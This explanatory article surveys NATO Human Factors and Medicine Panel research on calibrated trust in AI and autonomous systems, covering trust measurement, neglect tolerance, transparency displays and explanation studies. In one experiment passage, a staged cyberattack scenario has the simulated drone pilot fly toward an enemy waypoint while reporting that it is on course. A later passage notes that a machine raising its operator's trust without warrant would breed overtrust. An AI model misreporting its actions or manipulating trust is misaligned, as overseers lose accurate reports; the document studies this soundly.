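# NATO Human Factors and Medicine Panel research on calibrated trust in AI and autonomous systems

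## What the Panel is and what it means by calibrated trust

The Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel is one of the technical panels of NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), through which the alliance's members pool their defence research. Since the late 1990s, its groups have studied, among other topics, how pilots, drone operators and commanders work with automated systems and, more recently, with artificial intelligence. Trust is a recurring subject in that work, because an operator who trusts a system too much will act on its mistakes, while one who trusts it too little will leave it unused when it would help. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand.

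### How the Panel works

The STO reports to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors. It began as an advisory group for aerospace research, which NATO set up in 1952. Most of its research now falls under a Collaborative Programme of Work, which had 343 activities under way on 1 January 2024, according to NATO STO's *CPoW 2024* (2024). Roughly 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts take part. Seven committees, including the HFM Panel, ran the programme at the start of that year, and NATO STO counted eight in its highlights for 2024.

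*NATO Panel Meetings*, from the American Center for the Study of Traumatic Stress (CSTS), describes the Panel's mission as providing the science for the health, protection and performance of people in military operations, including the fit between personnel and their technology. Much of this work has no link to AI. For example, the Turkish Ministry of National Defence lists task groups for 2025 to 2028 on digital mental performance training and cardiac screening of aircrew.

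A new activity needs the support of at least four nations and the unanimous consent of the committee. For a full-scale project, the senior national research leaders on the Science and Technology Board then have two weeks in which to object. The activity can take several forms, and these differ in how much work lies behind the resulting document:

- An exploratory team runs a feasibility or pilot study to find out whether an idea deserves a larger project. It does not normally need the Board's approval.
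- A research task group brings national experts together on a set problem for up to three years. It may include a field trial or a joint demonstration of technology.
- A workshop is an intensive exchange among experts on one specific topic, and ends in published proceedings.
- A symposium has the format of an academic conference, with keynote addresses, talks and posters, and also leads to a publication.

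The three-year limit seems to be flexible in practice. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for one of the Panel's symposia, draws on four years of work by the task group HFM-330.

None of these formats includes a laboratory. The nations pay for their own experts and bring their own studies, whereas the STO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, Italy, does research in house for paying customers. An HFM document on trust is therefore usually a review of existing research, a record of expert discussion or a collection of national projects. It seldom reports an experiment that the Panel itself designed and ran, although the mission text that CSTS reproduces lists collaborative experiments and shared field trials among the Panel's methods.

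How much weight a recommendation can bear depends partly on whether it comes from a task group or a symposium paper. If a task group endorses a way of designing displays, specialists from several countries have agreed on it. The evidence that the design works comes from the studies behind the endorsement, which were usually done outside the group. A symposium paper reflects only its writers' judgement.

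### Trust in the Panel's work since 1988

Teamwork and trust were the common theme of the Human-Electronic Crew workshops, held from 1988 to 1997, before the Panel had its present name. The workshops dealt with the military cockpit, where designers hoped a computer could serve as a crew member alongside the pilot. The Panel took up the subject at a meeting in Edinburgh in 1998.

Over the next two decades, three task groups extended this work beyond the cockpit. Task groups 017 and 170 studied people who supervise uninhabited vehicles. HFM-247 studied human-autonomy teaming, which means designing people and autonomous systems to work as interdependent partners while the human keeps authority. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA progress update for that group, comes close to defining calibrated trust. According to the update, when automation shows the reasoning behind its recommendations, operators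 can trust it more when trust is appropriate and less when it is not, which lets them focus their supervision on the functions that need it.

The 2018 symposium HFM-300 still focused on human-autonomy teaming, but the emphasis then moved to control. Exploratory team 178 came next, followed by HFM-322, a 2021 workshop on meaningful human control of AI-based systems, and HFM-330, a task group on the same subject. The group's report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

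The HFM-377 symposium, which had 180 participants from 28 countries, applied the idea to information warfare. Its executive summary, NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, describes the fear of "killer robots" as a perceived problem and the speed and complexity of modern warfare as the real one. One of the symposium's papers is about trust in AI agents.

Trust was a main topic in the early workshops. In the later activities it is usually one theme among several, and readers have to infer the Panel's view of it from chapters and individual papers more than from a single statement of doctrine.

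### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The vocabulary comes from general human-factors research, especially two review articles. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the same definition. Both conditions matter because people don't need trust if they can check every answer instantly and effortlessly, and they aren't really trusting anything if they lose nothing by a wrong answer.

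Trustworthiness is how well a system actually performs and behaves in a given context, regardless of what anyone believes about it. People judge it on different grounds, which Lee and See grouped under performance, process and purpose. For example, the user of a route planner for supply convoys may know that its past routes were good (performance), that it depends on satellite positioning (process), and that its makers built it for supply, not combat (purpose). The user could learn little from its good record alone about how it would perform when the enemy is jamming satellite signals.

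Reliance is observable behavior, such as following a system's advice, leaving the autopilot on, or skipping the check of the raw image. Trust can influence how much people rely on a technology, as the National Academies note, but so can other things. An overloaded operator may rely on a system he distrusts because he has no time for anything else, while a confident operator may ignore a system she trusts because she trusts her own eyes more. Counting how often people accept a machine's advice therefore doesn't, alone, measure their trust in it.

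Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) had already named the ways in which reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator stops monitoring the automation or lets it bias a decision. It involves no bad intent. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and the typical cause the paper gives is an alarm that has gone off falsely so often that the crew ignore it. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard to how this affects the operator's performance, so the operator is not always to blame.

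Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and undertrust disuse. But overtrust and undertrust are attitudes, while misuse and disuse are behaviors, and the difference becomes clear once they are measured.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Suppose a classifier that names the type of vehicle in drone pictures is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. Its operator's trust is 80% in any weather, meaning she expects eight answers in ten to be right. These figures are illustrative.

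| Weather | Classifier is right | Operator's trust | Error in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 80% | 15 points too low |
| Fog | 60% | 80% | 20 points too high |
| Equal numbers of clear and foggy pictures | 77.5% | 80% | 2.5 points too high |

On average she looks almost perfectly calibrated. If there were four clear pictures for every three foggy ones, the match would be exact, since (4 × 95 + 3 × 60) / 7 = 80. An evaluator who compared her overall rating with the overall accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though her trust is off by 15 points on every clear picture and 20 points on every foggy one.

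How much harm this does depends on how well she identifies vehicles without the classifier. Suppose she can identify 75% by eye in any weather, knows this, and follows whichever source she thinks is better. She will then always follow the classifier, because 80% is more than 75%. That is the right choice in clear weather, but in fog it is misuse, because the classifier is right only 60% of the time. Over equal numbers of clear and foggy pictures, she gets 77.5% right, while a colleague who switched sources with the weather would get 85%.

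If she were more skilled and could identify 85% by eye, she would always ignore the classifier. Her overtrust in fog would be as large as before but would do no harm, because she would never act on it. In clear weather, though, she would lose ten points of accuracy by not using the classifier, which is disuse. Her trust is the same in both versions, and only her skill has changed.

The underlying problem is poor resolution. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. The classifier loses 35 points between clear weather and fog, but her trust does not change. Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration. An operator whose trust falls from 70% in clear weather to 35% in fog matches the drop exactly, but still undertrusts the classifier by 25 points in both conditions.

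Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity means that a person judges the parts or modes of a system separately. The drone's software might find vehicles reliably but often misidentify them, and an operator who judged the system as a whole would trust both functions equally. Temporal specificity means that trust keeps up with changes from one moment to the next. If fog rolls in during the flight, the level of trust that was right at take-off is no longer right.

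The operator can see fog, but many failures have causes she cannot see, such as a faulty sensor or a type of vehicle missing from the training data. She then has no cue to adjust her trust unless the system gives her one. The example also assumes that the 95% and 60% figures are known. In the field, there is no figure for her trust to match unless somebody has already tested the classifier in conditions like those she faces. A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of mistakes, such as taking an ambulance for a tank and taking one truck for another.

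Calibrating an operator's trust does not improve the system. If a classifier is right 60% of the time in fog, an operator who expects exactly that has calibrated trust, but the classifier is still poor.

### Why trust bears on meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is people's ability to make informed choices in time to influence what an AI-based system does. People can exercise it in real time or in advance, alone or jointly, and directly or indirectly, according to NATO STO's HFM-330 report. The reasons for keeping people involved vary with the system and its use. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement* lists performance, resilience, safety, legality and the ethical commitments of the states concerned.

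Trust affects whether the choices are informed and timely. The operator who overtrusts the classifier in fog is in control on paper, since she has the authority to reject its answer and perhaps the time, but she sees no reason to do so. An operator who undertrusts it may check each answer by hand until it is too late to act. Participants in the HFM-377 symposium were still asking for robust ways to evaluate such control, so an outsider may not be able to readily tell a considered approval from a reflexive one.

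When control comes in advance, the commander's trust is what matters, because the commander decides whether to run the classifier in fog. If the commander bases that decision on the 80% average, the operator inherits the error before she sees any pictures.

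## How trust is measured and adjusted

Twenty scientists from seven nations took part in the task group HFM-247, which based its work on ten national technical activities. Its final report lists continuous trust calibration as one of six areas that still need research.

Christopher Miller, who evaluated the HFM-322 workshop on meaningful human control, identified five recurring concerns and ranked trust first. He complained that people define the word loosely and use it too much, but he still named accurate calibration as the goal. When definitions are loose, two projects can both report that they raised trust even though one changed a feeling and the other changed a habit of use.

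Calibrating trust means measuring how much the operator trusts the system, estimating how much trust the system deserves in the current context, comparing the two, and then adjusting the display, the training or the division of tasks. These four steps repeat because the context keeps changing, and any of them can fail.

### Measuring the operator's trust

*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing measures of trust into self-report, behavior and physiology.

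Self-report is the most common way to measure trust. According to Thayer, Wildman and Carroll, its weaknesses include people's wish to give answers that look good and the difficulty of judging an abstract feeling in hindsight. A questionnaire at the end of a mission also measures trust as if it were constant, although it may have risen and fallen several times since take-off. Hartzler tested a measure in which operators report their trust in real time. Operators showed more high-trust behavior when they reported high trust, which suggests that their answers reflected their actual trust.

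*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from the premise that existing trust surveys, which come from research on human colleagues or on automation, may miss what is specific to teams of humans and autonomous systems. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, researchers wrote a survey specifically about AI weapon systems. They also joined soldiers on a live exercise, recorded problems with the equipment, and used the recordings to set up a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems.

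Instead of asking operators how much they trust a system, an evaluator can record how often they accept its recommendations, how often they check them first, and how long each check takes. These behavioral measures show reliance, which can differ from reported trust. In one study that de Visser and colleagues describe, people put moral questions to an agent built on the language model GPT-3. They rated it as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it in future. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) sets out to connect trust with reliance while accounting for differences in people's dispositions.

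Physiological measures are the least intrusive because people don't have to answer questions, but they are the hardest to interpret. De Visser's group recorded the brain activity of people who watched algorithms perform a task. Two electrical responses to the algorithms' answers differed between reliable and unreliable algorithms. One of them grew as people's trust ratings rose, but the relationship was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.18. The finding supports using such signals to study groups in a laboratory, but it does not show that a headset could measure how much an individual operator trusts a particular drone at a given moment.

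Each measure has blind spots, so it makes sense to combine them. The programme for NATO STO's HFM-377 symposium in October 2024 lists a talk by Andrea Krausman on a toolkit for continuous, data-driven assessment of human-machine teams. Such a toolkit could pair short questionnaires with an automatic record of who messages whom. *Team Metrics* (2024), which Michael Tolston presented at the same symposium, argues for distributed measures of teaming, coordination and readiness when several people control several drones. Both projects assess the state of the whole team, and a team can coordinate badly for reasons unrelated to trust.

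Measuring trust one operator at a time may also miss where it came from. The National Academies committee judged that trust depends partly on reputation, including gossip. A crew member who has never used a system may distrust it after hearing what happened to another crew.

Laura Humphrey, a panellist in the Panel's discussions, doubted that trust can be measured in numbers. Her doubt is most serious when an operator's trust is compared with the system's reliability. Operators who give a system four out of five on a questionnaire do not necessarily mean that they expect it to be right 80% of the time, and they may not have any percentage in mind.

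### Estimating what the system deserves

The other half of the comparison is the system's trustworthiness, and here the usual starting point is its test record. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), in *IMPACTS*, argue that designers should establish trustworthiness before a system enters service and also build in indicators that track how it varies with context during use. Their model, which comes from Canada's defence research agency and air force, names seven characteristics a system needs if it is to gain and keep its human partner's trust:

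- **Intention:** the system's behavior shows that it supports the same goal as its partner.
- **Measurability:** people can observe its behavior, measure its actions and analyse its patterns over time.
- **Performance:** it is consistent, does what its designers meant it to do, seldom makes errors and meets human expectations.
- **Adaptivity:** it adjusts to changes in the person, the system and the surroundings.
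- **Communication:** it exchanges information with the right person at the right time and in a usable form.
- **Transparency:** it shows its goals, reasoning and expected outcomes.
- **Security:** it keeps behaving as designed when someone attacks it.

The list covers more than accuracy. A target classifier that is right 95% of the time in tests would still fail on security if an enemy could fool it with a painted pattern. But the list includes no method for weighing its seven items against one another, so it cannot by itself determine how much an operator should trust a system.

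Hou and colleagues used the model to design a decision aid for engaging targets as a situation changes. Experts who controlled several unmanned vehicles in a large-scale exercise gave it positive feedback. This is evidence that experienced users found the aid acceptable and useful, but it is weaker evidence about calibration, because people can like an aid they overtrust. To test calibration, the evaluators would have needed to know whether the experts accepted the aid's good advice and rejected its bad advice.

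A system's test record becomes less informative the more its task changes. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for HFM-377, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee point out that capable, interactive AI challenges the older picture of a high-performing machine doing a well-defined task under a human supervisor. An autopilot holding altitude has a clear standard of success. When an AI agent helps plan an operation, even experts may disagree about whether its answer was right, and there may be no success rate against which to calibrate trust.

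### Comparing trust with trustworthiness

Giving people exact accuracy figures does not guarantee that their trust will match a system's reliability, as an experiment reported by de Visser and colleagues shows. Participants supervised four drones with target-recognition software, and could check the images before deciding whether the software was right. For some participants all four drones were always right, while for others the first drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. The researchers told some people in each group how accurate the drones were and left the rest to find out for themselves.

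People without the figures rated the faulty drone about as highly as the perfect ones and checked it about as often. People with the figures trusted the faulty drone much less and checked it more, as they should. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than people whose drones were all perfect. The researchers call this system-wide trust, a failure of what Lee and See called functional specificity.

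The extra checks wasted time, since those three drones never made a mistake. In a real operation the checks might be sensible, because a fault in one drone could be the first sign of a fault in software that all four share. Distrusting the other drones because one is faulty is therefore an error only if the faults are independent. In the experiment they were, and the participants had been told the accuracy of each drone. Combining accuracy information with scenario-based training gave the best checking rates and response times.

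### Adjusting trust through training

There are several ways to reduce a known mismatch. Designers can change the display, for instance to show how confident the system is. Commanders can reassign tasks, such as by returning vehicle identification to the crew in fog, which works even if the crew's trust stays miscalibrated. Trainers can lower expectations that are too high, which researchers call dampening. Repair strategies aim to raise trust that is too low. De Visser and colleagues cite reviews in which dampening, repair and explanation did not always work.

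Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested training with 30 teams of three. Each team flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. The navigator and photographer were participants who believed that the pilot was a computer program with limited language skills. The pilot was actually a person in another room following a script, which let the researchers stage failures at chosen times.

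Ten teams received each kind of training. Control training covered the basics. In coordination training, the pilot set an example of good communication by sending or requesting essential information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. In calibration training, the researchers warned participants that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. The pilot was also slow to respond during practice, and a researcher told participants to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

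Each team then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures from the second mission on. Some were equipment failures, such as the photographer's flight data vanishing from the screen. In three others the pilot was at fault: it failed to understand messages, applied the wrong speed and altitude, and, in a simulated cyberattack, flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course.

| Outcome | Coordination training | Calibration training |
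|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better than control (p = 0.024) | No improvement |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No improvement | No improvement |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better than control (p = 0.007) | No significant difference from control (p = 0.173) |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference from control (p = 0.164) | Higher than control (p = 0.002) |

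Calibration training kept trust up but did not help teams cope when the pilot failed. Johnson and colleagues think the warnings prepared people for failures, so each failure damaged their trust less. That is plausible, but steady trust is not the same as calibrated trust. An operator who ignores every failure would also report the same trust after the first and last missions. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to compare people's expectations with how often the pilot was right. The trust result also comes from a single question, and a longer questionnaire on the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant effect.

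The lack of a performance benefit is limited evidence against calibrating trust. Calibrated trust is most useful when people can choose between the machine and something else, but only the pilot could steer the drone, so a participant who rightly distrusted it had no alternative. The experiment was also small, with ten teams per condition and three pilot failures per team. It does show that warning people about a machine's weaknesses will not teach them how to respond, whereas the teams with coordination training had practised something they could use.

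### When the machine adjusts too

In Johnson's experiment, the people adjusted their trust. De Visser and colleagues propose that people and machines should both adjust trust continuously, and accordingly define it as a process of setting and updating a policy for dealing with another agent in risky situations. Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Such differences are part of the reason the term is hard to define.

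In their model, each partner repeatedly watches the other, predicts how trustworthy it will be, judges the risk of working together as they do now, and adopts a "trust stance". If the partner then does better or worse than predicted, the error leads to a correction. Partners can also try to influence this process, for example by admitting a limitation before it causes trouble. Over time, helpful and harmful acts add up to a balance of goodwill, or "relationship equity", which affects whether the partners work by informal understanding or by explicit rules.

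If a drone detects that its operator is checking every image, including those it almost never gets wrong, it could show her its record on such images or prompt her to check only the difficult ones. Hou and colleagues suggest other responses to broken trust, including more frequent communication, different detection thresholds and slower but more accurate algorithms.

A more accurate algorithm makes the drone more trustworthy, while more frequent or friendlier messages may only make the operator trust it more. A machine that adapts to raise its operator's trust without checking whether that trust is warranted would produce overtrust. It would also need to measure the operator's trust in real time, so it would be subject to all the weaknesses of questionnaires, behavior counts and brain signals. The mutual model is best read as a research plan. The studies that de Visser and colleagues describe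 alongside it test parts of the idea, such as drone supervision, but not the full cycle.

### How long a system can be left alone

Miller drew on the concept of neglect tolerance, which is the time a system can go unattended before its performance falls below an agreed threshold. This time measures the system's trustworthiness in minutes, the same unit that measures the operator's trust, which is how long she is willing to leave the system unattended.

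Suppose a drone's performance starts at 0.95 and decays without attention, so that after t minutes it is 0.95·e^(−kt). The true value of k is 0.02 per minute, and the lowest acceptable performance is 0.80. Performance falls to that level at t = ln(0.95/0.80)/k, or about 8.6 minutes. The curve and numbers are illustrative and not Miller's.

An operator who doesn't know k has to act on a belief about it. Suppose also that each visit takes two minutes and restores performance to 0.95. The operator can visit other drones while one runs unattended, so her belief about k also determines how many drones she thinks she can handle.

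| Operator's belief about k | Time before she returns | Actual performance when she returns | Drones she thinks she can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (overtrust) | 17.2 minutes | 0.67 | 9 |
| 0.02 (calibrated) | 8.6 minutes | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.04 (undertrust) | 4.3 minutes | 0.87 | 3 |

The overtrusting operator lets each drone's performance stay below the threshold for half the time she is away. The undertrusting operator never lets performance drop that far, but she attends to drones that don't need it yet and flies two fewer than she could. If the mission has only three drones and she has nothing else to do, her caution does very little harm.

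A real system's performance may not decline smoothly. A drone can perform perfectly for 20 minutes and then lose its satellite signal, in which case the average rate of decline is a poor guide to when the operator should check it. A long gap between checks is not always a sign of trust, since the operator may be busy with another drone.

Miller also proposed an ethical version of neglect tolerance, which is how long a system can go unattended before its conduct falls below an ethical standard. This could be much shorter than the ordinary neglect tolerance. For example, a drone tracking a military convoy might keep identifying vehicles accurately as the convoy enters a crowded town, but the case for leaving the drone unattended would be weaker there. An ethical threshold is also harder to set, because a single grave error may be unacceptable even when average performance is excellent.

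### Certifying the team

A test of the machine alone can't predict a result that also depends on the operator's beliefs about the machine. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, therefore argued in a keynote to one of the Panel's meetings that authorities should certify the human-machine team and not only the machine. With the vehicle classifier described earlier, for instance, the same software gave better results with one operator than with another.

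Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) stated in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for the American defence department's evaluators, that human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation. Certifying these teams would require a standard for what humans and machines must achieve together, and test crews with skills and training similar to those of the eventual users. The tests would have to include system failures, because a crew that overtrusts a system appears to perform very well as long as the system works.

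They would also be expensive. Johnson's experiment took some 210 hours of testing, in 30 sessions of about seven hours, to compare only three kinds of training on one simulated drone. A certifier would have to decide how many crews to test, and whether the certificate covers every crew with the same training or only those that passed. A software update would raise the question again, even if it made the machine more accurate, because the crew would still expect the old version's mistakes.

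## Transparency and explanations for operators

A crew that receives new software has to learn what it does well and badly. To help with this, the Panel's groups look mainly to the system itself, which should show operators what it is doing and how much to trust it.

HFM-247 points to four ways to help operators and autonomous systems work together. Transparency means showing the operator what the system is doing and why, the outcome it predicts and the confidence level of that prediction. Explicit communication of intent means that each partner states its aim, so that when a drone leaves its route, the operator knows it is avoiding a storm rather than malfunctioning. A working agreement sets out before the mission who does what. It might allow the drone to change altitude by itself but require it to request approval before crossing a border. Dialogue management governs when and how the partners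 exchange messages, including whether a fuel warning may interrupt a radio call.

According to Miller's evaluation, the design panel at the HFM-322 workshop preferred a "chatty co-pilot" to a "silent autopilot". A silent autopilot can compensate for a growing fault until it reaches its limit, then hand a barely flyable aircraft to a pilot who did not know anything was wrong. The panel asked for systems that state their confidence, answer "why?" and "why not?", warn when they near the limits of their competence, and show when human control has been lost.

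### How each kind of information should change trust

The vehicle classifier from the earlier example is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog. If it displays a confidence of 60% beside a picture, the operator should lower her trust for that picture only and look at the image herself. This takes a glance at every picture, plus time for the checks. It also requires an accurate confidence figure, because a classifier that displayed 90% in fog would make her overtrust worse.

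An explanation gives the operator something to check against what she can see. If the classifier reports a tank because it detected a gun barrel, but she can see that the "barrel" is a fallen pole, she should reject the report and be warier of similar ones. Checking takes longer than reading a number. If she reads the explanation without checking it, she has spent time without learning whether the report is right.

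Asking "Why not?" is useful when the operator already has another answer in mind, such as an ambulance. If she learns that the classifier has no category for ambulances, she should stop trusting it on any vehicle that might be one, however well it does on tanks. The question is hardest to ask when she is busiest, because she has to think of the alternative herself.

A warning about the limits of the system's competence should lower the operator's trust before the system's first mistake and keep it low until conditions improve. The warning requires no attention until it appears, but frequent false warnings would lead the operator to ignore it.

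A loss-of-control signal means that the operator's commands no longer have any effect, perhaps because the radio link is down. It does not indicate whether the classifier is right. She should stop counting on being able to step in later, and should use whatever other means she has. The signal is simple to display, but it may come too late to help.

All these messages compete for the operator's visual and auditory attention. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a virtual-reality cockpit in which software flies a dogfight and the pilot can take over at any time. The helmet display showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the direction and force of coming turns. Pilots found the offensive/defensive cue useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance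 of winning was hard to compute, and the display had little room for any of these cues. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow.

A system can save the operator's attention by showing a cue only when her trust is wrong in a way that would change her decision. Taylor cites a rule by Okamura and Yamada (2020) that compares the system's actual probability of success (P_auto), the probability the operator believes it has (P_trust), and her own probability of success without it (P_man).

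- Warn of overtrust if P_trust > P_man > P_auto.
- Warn of undertrust if P_trust < P_man < P_auto.

The drone operator's trust in the classifier was 80% in any weather. If she can identify 75% of vehicles by eye, the rule triggers a warning in fog, because her trust is above 75% while the classifier's accuracy is only 60%. It triggers no warning in clear weather, where her trust is 15 points too low but she follows the classifier anyway. If she can identify 85% by eye, she gets a warning of undertrust in clear weather and none in fog. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, all four kinds of cue improved calibration compared with no cue. But the rule needs a live estimate of the operator's trust, which is hard to get.

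### Accuracy against willingness to take correction

The design panel also held that a less accurate system that people can correct may be more useful than an accurate one they do not trust. For example, suppose an operator correctly identifies 75% of vehicles by eye. If she distrusts and ignores a classifier that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy stays at 75%. If she instead uses a classifier that is right 80% of the time, and she corrects half its mistakes, her accuracy rises to 90%.

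That result assumes she never spoils a correct answer. If she wrongly "corrects" one right answer in ten, the pair's accuracy drops to 82%. This still beats the neglected classifier, but she would do better by following the more accurate one. So the design panel's claim holds if the crew's distrust is hard to change and they are good at spotting errors. If an hour of training would persuade them to use the more accurate system, that system would be the better choice.

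### Experiments with confidence displays

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with a neural network to help detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest saw a continually updated display of its confidence, including the recent trend.

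Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence for the HFM-322 recommendation because the participants were professionals and the study measured how well they flew as well as how they felt about the aid.

But the display also encouraged a bad habit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that many of the pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes correct. A hypothetical choice between two options illustrates how much this habit can reduce accuracy. Half of an aid's advice comes with high confidence and is right 90% of the time, and the operator always follows it. The other half comes with low confidence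 and is right 60% of the time.

| What the operator does with low-confidence advice | Right on those decisions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it | 60% | 75% |
| Rejects it and takes the other option | 40% | 65% |
| Works out the answer herself, with 70% accuracy | 70% | 80% |

An operator who had no confidence display and always followed the aid would be right 75% of the time. One who treats low confidence as a reason to disagree does worse. Low confidence is better treated as a reason to check, but only if the operator has time and can be right more than 60% of the time on her own.

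Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing people how confident a decision aid was in its recommendations. They had 131 students at the University of Western Australia choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The aid recommended one vehicle for each mission and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, each recommendation came with a confidence label, either "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

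The students used the labels. When confidence was low, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, took longer, and reported a higher workload. They became less willing to agree but no better at telling good advice from bad.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one display helped and the other did not. Professional pilots may make better use of confidence information than students, and a trend graph gives more information than a two-word label. But detail alone doesn't seem to be enough. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, in which people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots. Seeing an aid's certainty did not help them, whether it was shown as a rating, odds or a percentage.

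### Experiments with showing the reasoning

The same students also saw two versions of the aid's reasoning, for 100 missions each. The design followed the Situation-Awareness Agent-Based Transparency (SAT) model, which is common in military research and has three levels: the system's goals, the reasoning behind its advice, and the outcomes it predicts. The low-transparency version showed only how much weight the aid gave to time, fuel and detectability. The high-transparency version also showed how the aid made its calculations, which environmental factors it included, and how these would affect each vehicle.

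With more transparency, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They also trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. The benefit is probably modest. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment with the same kind of task, took an effect of d = 0.43 from earlier studies by the same researchers and describes it as small to medium. The confidence labels worked no better with high transparency than with low, although a low-confidence label could have prompted students to study the reasoning more closely.

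Other experiments have mostly had similar results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, nine of them military, selected from 1,714 search results. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve their grasp of the situation and their performance without adding to their workload. But an earlier review discussed in the paper found that researchers using the SAT model had interpreted its levels differently and got conflicting results. Designers told to make a system "transparent" must therefore still work out most of the design.

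The evidence that transparency raises trust when trust is warranted is stronger than the evidence that it lowers trust when trust is unwarranted, though NASA's *Human-Autonomy Teaming* predicted both effects. In two earlier studies by Tatasciore's group, transparency helped people tell good advice from bad, but mostly because they accepted more of the good advice. It also made them more inclined to accept advice in general. In a study by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency accepted more wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

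People's prior beliefs about an aid's reliability may explain part of this. Gegoff and colleagues, whose work Tatasciore and colleagues also describe, told people in advance how reliable an aid would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice from an aid they knew to be less reliable, but it did not undo their tendency to accept wrong advice from a highly reliable one, perhaps because they did not read its reasoning closely. If so, a transparent display protects operators least against the rare mistakes of a very good system, which are also the mistakes they are least prepared for.

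### Explanations from AI systems

A fixed display like the one in the Australian experiments shows the quantities that went into a calculation, but a language model can write a persuasive paragraph for any answer, right or wrong. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed in 2021 that more interpretable systems could make people overconfident, while Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations helped when they revealed where and why the AI might fail.

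Work from 2026 suggests that explanations often make people more confident or more inclined to agree without improving their judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after they saw an AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw its explanation, but their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many were ignoring good advice, and the explanations did not correct this.

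*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations slightly raised the share of correct advice that people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. The paper describes the combined result as a gain in appropriate reliance, but cautions that it does not prove people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

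The warning matters because the combined score depends on how often the AI is right. If those changes held, the score would rise by about 3 points with an AI that is right three times in four (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3) and fall by about half a point with one that is right one time in four. When an AI is usually right, people can improve their score just by agreeing with it more often.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers but not their ability to pick out the correct ones. People may think they understand a problem because the explanation was easy to read.

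In *AI, Take the Wheel*, however, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased warranted changes of answer ("appropriate switching") by 12%. Such explanations give people something to check, as the gun barrel did for the drone operator, but people may not check it. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), those who trusted the AI more followed its advice more (r = 0.425) and used the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Some people did use the AI's stated sources of uncertainty to decide when to trust it less.

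The evidence therefore favours short explanations that point to checkable facts and state the system's weaknesses. It gives little support to the idea that more talkative systems are always better. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and calls it a false assumption that explanations calibrate trust. It recommends making users reason about a recommendation themselves, for example by asking them why it might be wrong before they can accept it. This is practical for a staff officer planning next week's convoys but takes too long for a pilot in a dogfight.

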